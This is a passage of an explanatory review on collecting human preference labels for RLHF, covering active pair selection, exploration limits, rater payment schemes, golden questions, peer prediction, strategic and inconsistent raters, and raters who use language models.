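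Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept spending labels on responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Boltzmann exploration had no measure of uncertainty to correct its mistakes. On one prompt, where the better response should have won 57.5% of the time, it settled on the worse one. Double Thompson sampling also wavered on that prompt, but its estimates stayed uncertain long enough for it to recover.

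The language model never changed in these experiments. Dwaracherla and colleagues judged each reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 responses, so the savings in labels came from the choice of which pairs to label.

The 2026 experiment is harder to interpret because the choice of pairs was only one of several changes. Using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, it reduced the number of labels needed from 200,000 to fewer than 20,000, compared with an "offline" method that collects every label on the starting model's responses before any training. A version that updated both models after each batch but picked pairs at random also did much better than the offline method. Without a small positive "nudge" in the training signal, the performance of both continually updated versions eventually collapsed.

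*Efficient Exploration at Scale* also projects that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. The researchers got this figure by extending fitted curves, and a billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the measured comparison.

Both experiments simulated human choices with reward models. The 2024 model was built on Gemini Pro and agreed with about 75% of human choices in a test set. The 2026 model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The researchers made both simulators much larger than the models being trained so that the simulated choices would be hard to predict. But both give each response a single score and apply the Bradley–Terry model, so they can't represent two groups with opposite tastes. The savings are therefore good evidence for cases where raters broadly share one idea of quality, but much weaker evidence for cases where raters differ in the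 way Zhang and colleagues found.

### Studies in which random pairs did as well

Later comparisons are less favourable. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated candidate responses with 30 language models from 12 families, tried several rules for selecting one pair per prompt, and had another language model judge each pair. They used the resulting data both to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model directly. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points. The fine-tuning figure is an average over four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

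| How the rule picks a pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One sampled reward model's favourite and another's least favourite | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The largest difference in quality that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large and a small model from the same family | 13.7 | 10.0 |

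Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, did worse than random selection at both tasks. Melikidze and colleagues found that it often compared two strong answers, which gave the fine-tuned model little contrast to learn from. The rules designed to pick pairs with a large difference in quality did far better. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they beat random selection with 60,000 pairs.

The two results are compatible because the teams tested their reward models differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested only whether a model could find the best of 100 responses, so it made sense to focus on responses that might be the best. Melikidze and colleagues used a broader benchmark, where random pairs did quite well, probably because they were varied. A collector should therefore decide what its labels are for before it picks a rule for choosing responses.

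Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from active selection. Their rule picked prompts where the model's answers were most uncertain, then pairs with a large difference in estimated reward. Win rates were about the same as with random pairs, or lower, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did prevent some severe failures. On a harmlessness task, one small model lost an average of 9.6 points of general ability with random pairs, though results varied widely between runs, and almost none with selected pairs. The experiments covered only one selection rule, models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges. The extra computing time would matter less to a collector who pays people for every label, but only if selection reduced the number of labels needed.

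Researchers also disagree about how to measure the value of a comparison. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the classical criteria for designing experiments don't suit preference data. Their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real datasets.

Melikidze and colleagues saw a large benefit from rules that favour large differences in quality between responses, but Oh and colleagues, who also tried such rules, did not. This may be because Melikidze and colleagues could choose among responses from 30 models, whereas Oh and colleagues could choose only among responses from the model they were training.

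### Widen the list of candidates first

Meta's Community Alignment project shows how easily a collector can lengthen that list. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four varied responses together, without naming any particular values. The model could therefore make each response differ from those before it, which ordinary sampling cannot do. They call this method negatively correlated sampling.

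The instruction raised the share of four-response sets with at least one response that leaned towards traditional values from 15% to 60%. For "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, the share rose from 30% to 53%. If all prompts were alike, the 15% would mean that about 4% of ordinary responses leaned towards traditional values. A collector would need about 23 ordinary responses to have the same 60% chance of getting one that did.

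The varied candidates helped models learn even values that were already common. When the judge preferred secular values, models tuned on ordinary candidates barely moved towards them, although secular responses were plentiful. Models tuned on varied candidates moved clearly, presumably because the responses being compared now differed in how secular they were. The improvement appeared with all four training methods that Zhang and colleagues tried, from putting examples in the prompt to reinforcement learning. The AI judge was imperfect, agreeing with hand labels on 86% of pairs for secular against traditional values and 78% for self-expression against survival.

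The Community Alignment dataset records people's choices, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 prompts. A collector can use that overlap to see whether people disagree about a prompt, which is impossible with only one label per prompt.

Even with the instruction, 40% of sets had no response that leaned towards traditional values. A collector that knows what is missing could ask the model for it explicitly, but an open request for diversity may produce kinds of response nobody thought to list.

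The prompts should vary too. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that picking prompts uniformly at random can leave a model with a shortfall that more labels never remove. Their algorithm looks for the pair of responses to the same prompt whose difference is least like the differences between pairs already compared, and picks that prompt. A rater then compares the response to it that looks best with another that is promising but uncertain. Under their assumptions, the shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels.

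### Comparisons that cannot settle the question

Even good candidates don't guarantee useful comparisons. Many exploration algorithms are optimistic, meaning they treat an uncertain response as if it were as good as it could be given the data. This works well when each try reveals a reward, but *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how it can fail with comparisons.

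In their example, response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have a reward of 0. The algorithm measures every reward against a fixed benchmark made up mostly of A, but it compares two responses sampled from the current model. At first the model writes all three equally often, so the first pair leaves out A with probability 4/9. The label then shows only how B compares with C. Since nobody has compared either with A, the optimistic algorithm assumes that at least one of them has a reward as far above A's as possible, and it trains the model to almost never write A. The next pair is then very likely to leave out A too.

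Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the model stays far from the best one for about ½e^(*R*/β) rounds, where *R* is the largest possible reward. If *R* is 1, this is about 11,000 rounds when β is 0.1 and about 243 million when β is 0.05.

Always comparing a new response with one from the starting model would not reliably fix this, because the labels may not show which of two good responses is better. Suppose the starting model's response has a reward of 0 and two others have rewards of 10 and 8. They would lose to it about once in 22,000 and once in 3,000 comparisons, respectively. After a thousand comparisons of each, there is about a two-thirds chance that neither has lost, in which case the collector can't tell which is better. A single label comparing them directly would favour the better one 88% of the time.

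Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the general problem to the flat ends of the logistic curve. A small error in an estimated probability becomes an error in the reward equal to

error in reward ≈ error in probability / *p*(1 − *p*)

If the true difference in reward is 2, an error of 0.001 in the probability means an error of about 0.01 in the reward. If the difference is 10, the same formula gives about 22, more than the difference itself. The guarantees for earlier algorithms therefore required exponentially more labels as the range of rewards grew. This is most worrying for questions with one correct answer, where nearly everyone prefers the same response.

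Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential by replacing the comparison partner in stages. The algorithm first learns to beat the starting model, then uses the improved model as the partner for the next stage. Each stage raises the reward by at least a fixed amount, so the number of stages grows in proportion to the range *R*, and the number of labels grows as *R*⁷. This settles an open question in the theory, but a plain e^*R* stays below *R*⁷ until *R* is about 21, so the method won't necessarily save labels for ordinary differences in taste.

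The experiments, which used a reward model as the judge, show smaller effects than the theory might suggest. After three rounds, the new algorithm's model beat the starting model in 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for standard training. A separate test supports the warning about weak partners. Between the second and third rounds, the model's win rate over the starting model rose from 87% to 91% when both responses came from the current model, and from 87% to 89% when one response always came from the starting model. In the latter case, the rewards of the model's responses hardly changed.

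Li and Yan propose a similar remedy, which compares a response from the latest model with one from the previous version. They prove that the loss then depends only polynomially on the range of rewards, but their proof covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of responses.

An algorithm may also explore less than its designers intended. Li, Oh and Li (2026), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, show that existing exploration bonuses can push a model back towards responses the starting model already favours. It would be sensible to read a sample of the chosen pairs before paying raters to label thousands more.

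### Exponential costs with different causes

In the theory of advice, exploration can also require exponentially many users, such as the 4.4 billion needed before advice could guarantee a single try. Assigning pairs to paid raters removes that barrier, but the statistical obstacles remain. Even a rater who follows every instruction cannot judge a response that no model has written, and will give the same verdict every time on a pair in which one response is clearly better.

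| Why the data are missing | What the cost can grow exponentially with | Do paid raters with assigned pairs remove the problem? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users refuse to try the unfamiliar style | How firmly they hold their beliefs, or the number of features | Yes | Payment or assignment |
| The model almost never writes it | The style's advantage in reward, divided by β | No | Asking the model for it, or having people write examples |
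| One response wins nearly every comparison | The difference in reward | No | Pairs of more similar quality |

A collector that looks only at the number of labels can confuse these cases. Raising raters' pay wouldn't help with the last two rows, and better candidates would make no difference to users who won't look at them. All three are also worst cases that may never occur in a given collection.

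### A budget for one missing style

Suppose a collector wants to know what share of raters prefer religious to secular consolation. About 400 direct comparisons would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A price of $2 a label is within the range for two minutes of work at Community Alignment's rates. At that price, the comparisons cost $800 if the collector chooses the pairs. The table shows what happens if the collector samples pairs at random instead.

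| How often the model writes religious consolation | Direct comparisons in 10,000 random pairs | Random pairs needed for 400 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | About 2,200 | $4,400 |
| 4% | 768 | About 5,200 | $10,400 |
| 1% | 198 | About 20,200 | $40,400 |
| 0.1% | 20 | About 200,000 | $400,000 |

This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of chosen pairs, because the collector also learns about other features from random pairs. If it cares about twenty features and tests each separately, it needs 8,000 labels, whereas random pairs may cover the common features without extra labels. A reasonable plan is to sample most pairs as usual and reserve part of the budget for the features they miss.

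Variety wastes labels when the collector already knows which response raters will prefer. If raters reject a garbled response 99% of the time, about 25 such labels give as much information about the difference in reward as one label on an even match. Fine-tuning may still benefit from clearly bad examples, but people don't have to label them. The last rule in the table from Melikidze and colleagues gave the best fine-tuning result without any labels, by counting the large model's answer as better than the small one's. There is also little point in asking whether raters like invented medical advice if the collector would never release a model that gives it.

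The variance rule can neglect responses that only a minority of raters prefer. Suppose 5% of raters want religious consolation. The reward models in an ensemble will soon all predict that it wins 5% of the time, and the rule will select other pairs. Without information about who is judging, the models cannot distinguish between each rater having a 5% chance of picking it and the same 5% of raters picking it every time.

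A small pilot is a cheap safeguard. If 30 raters all reject a style, probably fewer than 10% of people want it, since all 30 would reject a style that 10% want only about 4% of the time. But they would all reject a style that 5% want about one time in five. The collector should therefore run a separate pilot in each group that might differ. If half of one group wants the style, about 15 of the 30 labels from that group will favour it. Five such pilots would cost $300.

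## Make sure that paid labels are careful and honest

A pilot with 30 raters is informative only if they read both responses and report which one they prefer. The standard models of incentivised exploration leave this step out because the collector sees the reward as soon as somebody tries an arm. With preference data, the reward is whatever the rater reports, and a rater paid for every label can report anything.

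Assigning pairs removes a rater's reason to avoid unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't give the rater a reason to read them. At $2 a label, a rater who spends two minutes on each pair earns $60 an hour, while one who clicks after five seconds earns $1,440.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe carelessness with a simple model. A rater judges a pair properly with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If a share *p* of careful labels would favour a response, the share that the collector records is

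η*p* + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 5% of careful labels would favour religious consolation, and 20% of all labels are random. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 14%, so an unpopular style looks almost three times as popular as it is. Clear preferences also look weaker. A response that should win 88% of comparisons wins only 80%, and the reward model infers a difference in reward of 1.4 instead of 2. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this, because random labels always pull the result towards 50%.

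### A bonus for passing hidden checks

Many collectors mix in golden questions, whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a payment scheme that uses them. The company offers a fixed fee, plus a bonus if the rater does well enough on *n* golden questions. The rater then decides how carefully to work by weighing expected pay against effort.

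A rater who picks at random gets both golden questions right a quarter of the time, while a careful one nearly always does. A $0.50 bonus for getting both right therefore gives a careful rater about $0.375 more in expected pay than a random one. If the whole task has nine pairs, that is about 4 cents a pair, which wouldn't persuade many people to read two long responses.

More checks make the test harder to pass by luck. A random clicker gets ten out of ten only about once in a thousand attempts. But a careful rater who slips on 5% of questions would miss a perfect score 40% of the time, so the company has to allow some mistakes, and raters can take advantage of that. If a rater's effort stayed the same, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially as the company added checks. But a rater who knows that the test has become more reliable can relax until their accuracy is only just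 above the pass mark, where luck can again affect whether they pass.

Liu, Cai and colleagues compare the company's results with those of a company that could observe effort directly. They prove that the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* ln *n*), so going from 100 checks to 400 reduces it by a factor of about 2.3. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/*n*, if the payment rises steadily with the number of checks passed. The same increase in checks then reduces it by a factor of four. Both results assume that raters dislike risk and so want extra pay if their bonus is uncertain.

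The theory suggests two criteria for a golden question. Its answer should be nearly certain, or the company can't tell a careless rater from one with different tastes. It should also look like the other questions, or raters will save their effort for the golden ones. To find such questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues picked the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

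They then tested two kinds of check on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of responses and judged which response in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were checks, and people who got both right received a bonus worth half the basic fee. For 45 people, the checks looked like ordinary questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The table gives each group's accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

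| Type of check | Raters who passed both checks | Raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking checks separated good raters from bad ones slightly better, as the theory predicts. But the two gaps differed by only 4 points, which could easily be chance: with seven answers per person, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points even if equal numbers had passed and failed. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder. The raters who failed a check still got more than 80% of the other questions right, which suggests that most of them were reading.

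Checks also cost money when people fail them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro? (2026)*, a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers but still had to pay them, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33 instead of $40.98. At the same rejection rate, paying $2 per preference label would bring the cost of each usable label to about $4.56.

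### Asking the same rater twice

Many preference questions have no correct answer to check against. A company can have an expert label some of the same pairs, but a careful rater may honestly disagree with the expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many labels an inspector would need to judge one rater reliably. For three of the four datasets they studied, even an ideal test that used the true share of people preferring each response would need between 100 and 500 labels. They point out that a company that can afford to have experts inspect that many labels could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

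Their alternative is to show the rater some pairs twice and see whether the answers match. If a careful rater gives matching answers with probability 1 − δ/2, the chance that the two labels agree is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

Suppose δ is 0.1. A rater who is careful 95% of the time gives the same label again on 93% of repeated pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time does so on 86%. With about 110 repeats, this difference is twice its standard error. Suppose instead that an expert also labels the pairs, and that the expert and a careful rater each have a 70% chance of preferring the first response. The first rater would then agree with the expert on 57.6% of pairs and the second on 56.4%, and the same precision would take about 6,800 labels.

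If someone labels a thousand pairs a week, the collector can reasonably include 110 repeats. A crowdworker who judges nine pairs and leaves provides too little evidence to tell how careful that person was, so the collector can only estimate how careful such workers are as a group.

Repeating a comparison tests only whether a rater follows the same rule both times. A rater who always picks the shorter response will pass without reading either one.

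### Why unfamiliar responses are hard to check

Golden questions are usually picked from pairs on which reward models confidently agree. For example, a detailed answer paired with a vague one would make a reasonable check on raters. Exploratory pairs are usually picked where the models disagree, because those are often the pairs most worth labelling. But when the choice is between, say, religious and secular consolation, nobody can say which answer a careful rater should prefer.

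A single reward model can also be confident about an unfamiliar pair only because it is extrapolating from other material. If it predicts with 99% confidence that people prefer a secular consolation to a religious one, and the collector uses that pair as a check, raters who prefer the religious one will lose their bonus for answering honestly. The collector may then discard the rest of their labels too.

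If the checks leave out pairs with unfamiliar responses, they are harder to disguise as ordinary tasks. Raters can learn that nobody is checking the unfamiliar responses, which may also take longer to read, and so may take less care with them. A good score on the checks would then be weak evidence of care on the other pairs, and the assumption in Liu and colleagues' models that a rater is equally careful with every pair would be wrong.

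One solution would be to write checks in the unfamiliar style that test whether raters read carefully, regardless of which style they prefer. For example, if a user has written about their mother's death, both responses could offer religious consolation, but one could express sympathy for the loss of a father. A careful rater should reject that response whatever they think of religion. The collector could attach the bonus to these checks and pay a flat fee for every exploratory pair, without telling raters which pairs are checks.

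Disagreement between raters is also a poor sign of carelessness when a question is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation (2026)*, 165 American crowdworkers labelled texts of varying difficulty and disagreed more on those that had also divided other people or language models. A collector that drops raters for disagreeing would therefore lose most of them on the questions where people's views differ.

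### When a bonus pays people to hide their taste

In the golden-question models, a rater who works carefully also reports honestly. These two things can come apart if the collector pays for agreement, which is tempting when it has no correct answers. Suppose raters get an extra $0.50 when their label matches that of another rater picked at random. A rater who prefers religious consolation expects 80% of the others to choose the secular response. The expected bonuses are

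- honest label: 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.10
- label matching the expected majority: 0.8 × $0.50 = $0.40

This rater earns $0.30 less per label by answering honestly. If everyone who shares their taste chooses the higher pay, the collector records no support for a style that a fifth of raters prefer. The bonus also rewards laziness, since a rater can recognise the ordinary response at a glance and pick it.

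Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare people's answers and are designed to make honest answers earn more. One such rule pays more for agreeing on a rare answer. For example, two matching labels for the religious response might earn $2, while two for the secular one earn $0.50. People often take their own taste as a sign of what others like, so raters who prefer the religious response might expect 30% of others to choose it, while the rest expect 17.5%.

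| Rater's preference | Expected bonus for choosing religious | Expected bonus for choosing secular |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | $0.60 | $0.35 |
| Secular | $0.35 | $0.41 |

Both groups now do best by telling the truth. But the collector has to know roughly how rare each preference is before it can set the payments, and it was collecting the labels to find that out. Raters could also earn $2 every time if they all chose the religious response without reading anything.

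*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth (2024)*, a review of such schemes, describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues had crowdworkers play a simple peer-prediction game and showed them what they could earn. The players quickly coordinated on untruthful answers that paid better. People with no financial reason to be truthful often told the truth. However, telling the truth in that game took no effort, unlike reading two long responses, so the result is evidence that flat pay protects against lying, but not that it protects against carelessness.

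In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a scheme for comparisons that combines a bonus with a penalty. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each rater does best to be honest if the others are. The honest equilibrium also pays more than any other in which everybody follows the same rule. The proof requires people's preferences to be transitive in a strong sense: if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then a majority at least as large as either of those prefers A to C.

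A simple payment scheme shows how transitivity can help. Suppose a rater chooses A over B, and other raters have compared each of them with a third response, C. The collector pays a bonus if A beat C and deducts the same amount if B beat C. If A is more popular than B, it should beat C more often, so the rater gains on average. If everybody labels at random, the bonus and the penalty cancel out. But a rater who already knows that most people dislike A still does better by choosing B. The scheme therefore works best when nobody can guess the popular answer in advance, but raters often can when a response has an unfamiliar style.

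*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends peer payments to rankings. Each rater's payment depends on how many pairs of responses they put in the same order as one randomly drawn peer. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C and the other A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one. Under standard models of how people rank things, an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given level of payment. This matters for a rater who only needs to score high enough not to be dropped by the collector. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, had observed that no existing scheme naturally offered this guarantee without strong assumptions, and they built one for questions with two possible answers. In Yu's example models, people's rankings vary around a shared order, which poorly describes two groups with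 opposite tastes.

A payment scheme for preference labels should ideally reward both effort and honesty. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who decide how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They define three properties that a good scheme should have and propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but say they still hope to prove that it can satisfy them.

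### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters might work hard and still mislead the collector, because they care how the finished model behaves. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this possibility in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their setup, raters differ in how much they value each feature of a response, and the collector wants the model that is best for raters on average. A rater can choose labels that misrepresent their values.

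Suppose the collector estimates how much each of five raters likes flattery and then takes the average. Two raters give it a weight of −1, two give it −0.5, and the last gives it 2. The average is −0.2, so training should discourage flattery. The last rater's honest labels would favour the more flattering response 88% of the time. If this rater instead chooses it 99% of the time, their estimated weight rises to 4.6 and the average rises to 0.32. Training now encourages flattery, although four of the five raters dislike it.

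This particular trick would fail if the collector pooled all the labels, as ordinary RLHF does. With equal numbers of labels from each rater, the flattering response's share would rise only from about 43% to 46%. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that some methods designed to respect diverse preferences are open to manipulation. They prove that, for one such method, a single strategic rater can make the final model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one rater pretends to care about a feature that nobody really cares about, so no other rater's labels counter the false ones.

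If a method ensures that no rater can ever gain by misreporting, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit for *k* raters, or 20% for five. The proof treats the problem as an election and uses a classic theorem that any election rule immune to strategic voting must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between the same two candidates.

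Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection against lying. They estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. In the flattery example, the median stays at −0.5 however much the last rater exaggerates. A rater's potential gain from lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels roughly halve it.

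The guarantee requires each rater's own pairs to cover all the features well, which is stricter than requiring the pooled pairs to cover them. The collector must also be able to adjust the features independently. The median limits the influence of a sincere minority as much as that of a liar, which is another drawback for someone looking for unusual tastes. If a fifth of raters love religious consolation and the rest mildly dislike it, the median weight is negative.

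Whether raters behave like this depends on what they stand to gain. A contractor who supplies a few hundred labels out of a million and never uses the model has little reason to bother. The risk seems greater when a few raters each supply a large share of the data, or when volunteers have a stake in the result.

### Preferences that change when you ask again

Even an honest, careful rater may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this in two datasets where people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated two very similar items. In 20% of these, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the share was 36%, although the items there were less alike.

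The researchers examined 44 of the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion but had to give a score. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have built a preference on the spot. Someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases looked like simple mistakes in doing the task.

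These 44 cases all had a large change in score, so we can't use them to estimate how often people are inconsistent. The researchers also had to guess the reasons from the content. Comparisons may be steadier than scores, since a person who can't decide between 50 and 80 for a greeting might still know which of two greetings they like better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

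Unfamiliar responses are harder to check, because people tend to construct their judgement of something new on the spot. This makes asking the same question twice a weaker test. If a careful rater picks one of two consolations 70% of the time, depending on their mood, their two answers will match only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone clicking at random. Telling careful raters from random clickers would then take as many repeated questions as the expert check took labels.

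Dropping inconsistent raters can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements, but part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who gives everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

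They also tested whether a rater's background, politics or personality predicted inconsistency, and found that these explained almost none of it. A collector therefore can't solve the problem by choosing whom to hire. The collector could offer a "no preference" button, since survey answers change a lot when people can say that they don't know. To stop careless raters from using the button as a shortcut, it could appear only after they have had enough time to read both responses.

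The circumstances of the task can shift judgements too. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed which actions people preferred by first influencing how capable they believed the AI system to be. Similarly, a passenger may prefer a short road along a cliff to the long way round only if they trust the driver. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, warn that labels may also reflect the rater's state, particularly during long periods of distressing work. A collector could mix exploratory pairs about grief with lighter material and vary the order to check whether answers change as a session goes on.

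### Raters who let a language model do the work

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had been fired for using AI in their work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that they had used it on evaluation tasks, and that internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, Grammarly and even AI detectors.

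How often raters use a language model depends heavily on where the collector recruits them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and admitted only Americans whose earlier work had an approval rate above 98%. It flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific for using a language model, but 84% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the approval requirement offered little protection there. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together.

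*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era? (2026)* cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions, and notes that countermeasures such as blocking copy and paste reduce the practice but don't end it. Most of this evidence concerns written answers, so the rate could be quite different when raters only click on one of two responses. Although clicking takes no effort, raters could still use a language model to avoid the effort of reading the responses.

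AI use is especially hard to catch with the checks described above. If a golden question was chosen because a reward model predicts the answer with high confidence, a language model will probably get it right. A language model may also give matching answers when it is given the same pair twice. So a rater who leaves all the work to a language model can look more careful than one who does it honestly.

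The labels will then tend to lack unusual tastes. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that language models can make workers' output more alike. Suppose 20% of people prefer religious consolation, but 30% of labels come from a language model that always picks the secular response. Only 14% of the labels will then favour religious consolation. The collector has also paid human wages for AI feedback, which it could have bought much more cheaply. Lambert notes that many new teams already use AI feedback in place of human data.

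### Which signs point to which fault

No single quality measure can find all these problems, because raters with different faults pass the same tests. The signs in the table are inferences from the studies above, and the last column lists honest behaviour or other faults that could produce the same signs.

| Fault | Signs in the data | What else could look like this |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Fails clear checks, answers long pairs as fast as short ones, often picks the same side of the screen | Confusing instructions |
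| Copying the expected majority | Chooses unusual responses less often when the collector pays for agreement than when it pays a flat fee | A real dislike of those responses, if there is no flat-fee group to compare |
| Trying to steer the model | Passes checks and repeats, but almost always favours one feature, even on unrelated prompts | A strong sincere preference |
| No settled preference | Passes clear checks, but changes answers to the same pair after a few days or when the wording changes | Carelessness that affects only the harder pairs |
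| A different reading of the question | Gives consistent answers, but disagrees less with others once the collector defines "better" | A real difference in values |
| Using a language model | Passes checks, gives reasons worded like other raters' reasons, and matches a model even where people usually don't | A person with typical tastes who writes in a conventional way |

Raters may interpret the question differently, and this is easy to miss. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, and a reward model would treat their disagreement as a difference in taste. Interviewing a few raters about their choices is probably the quickest way to discover these differences in interpretation.

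A rater's overall agreement with a language model is weak evidence that the rater used AI. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that language models agree with people about as much as people agree with one another. The collector learns more from pairs where people often differ from the model when the collector watches them work.

A small experiment can show whether a bonus is suppressing unusual answers. The collector could give the same exploratory pair to 100 raters on a flat fee and 100 who earn a bonus for agreement. If 20 people in the first group choose the unusual response and only 5 in the second do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra 100 labels cost $200 plus bonuses. Payment for taking part could still inflate ratings in both groups, as in the work on reward drift, and both groups may differ from the people who leave voluntary feedback.

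Steering is the hardest fault to prove, because a rater who exaggerates can give the same labels as one who feels strongly. The collector can reduce the damage without deciding who is sincere by limiting how many labels any one person supplies.
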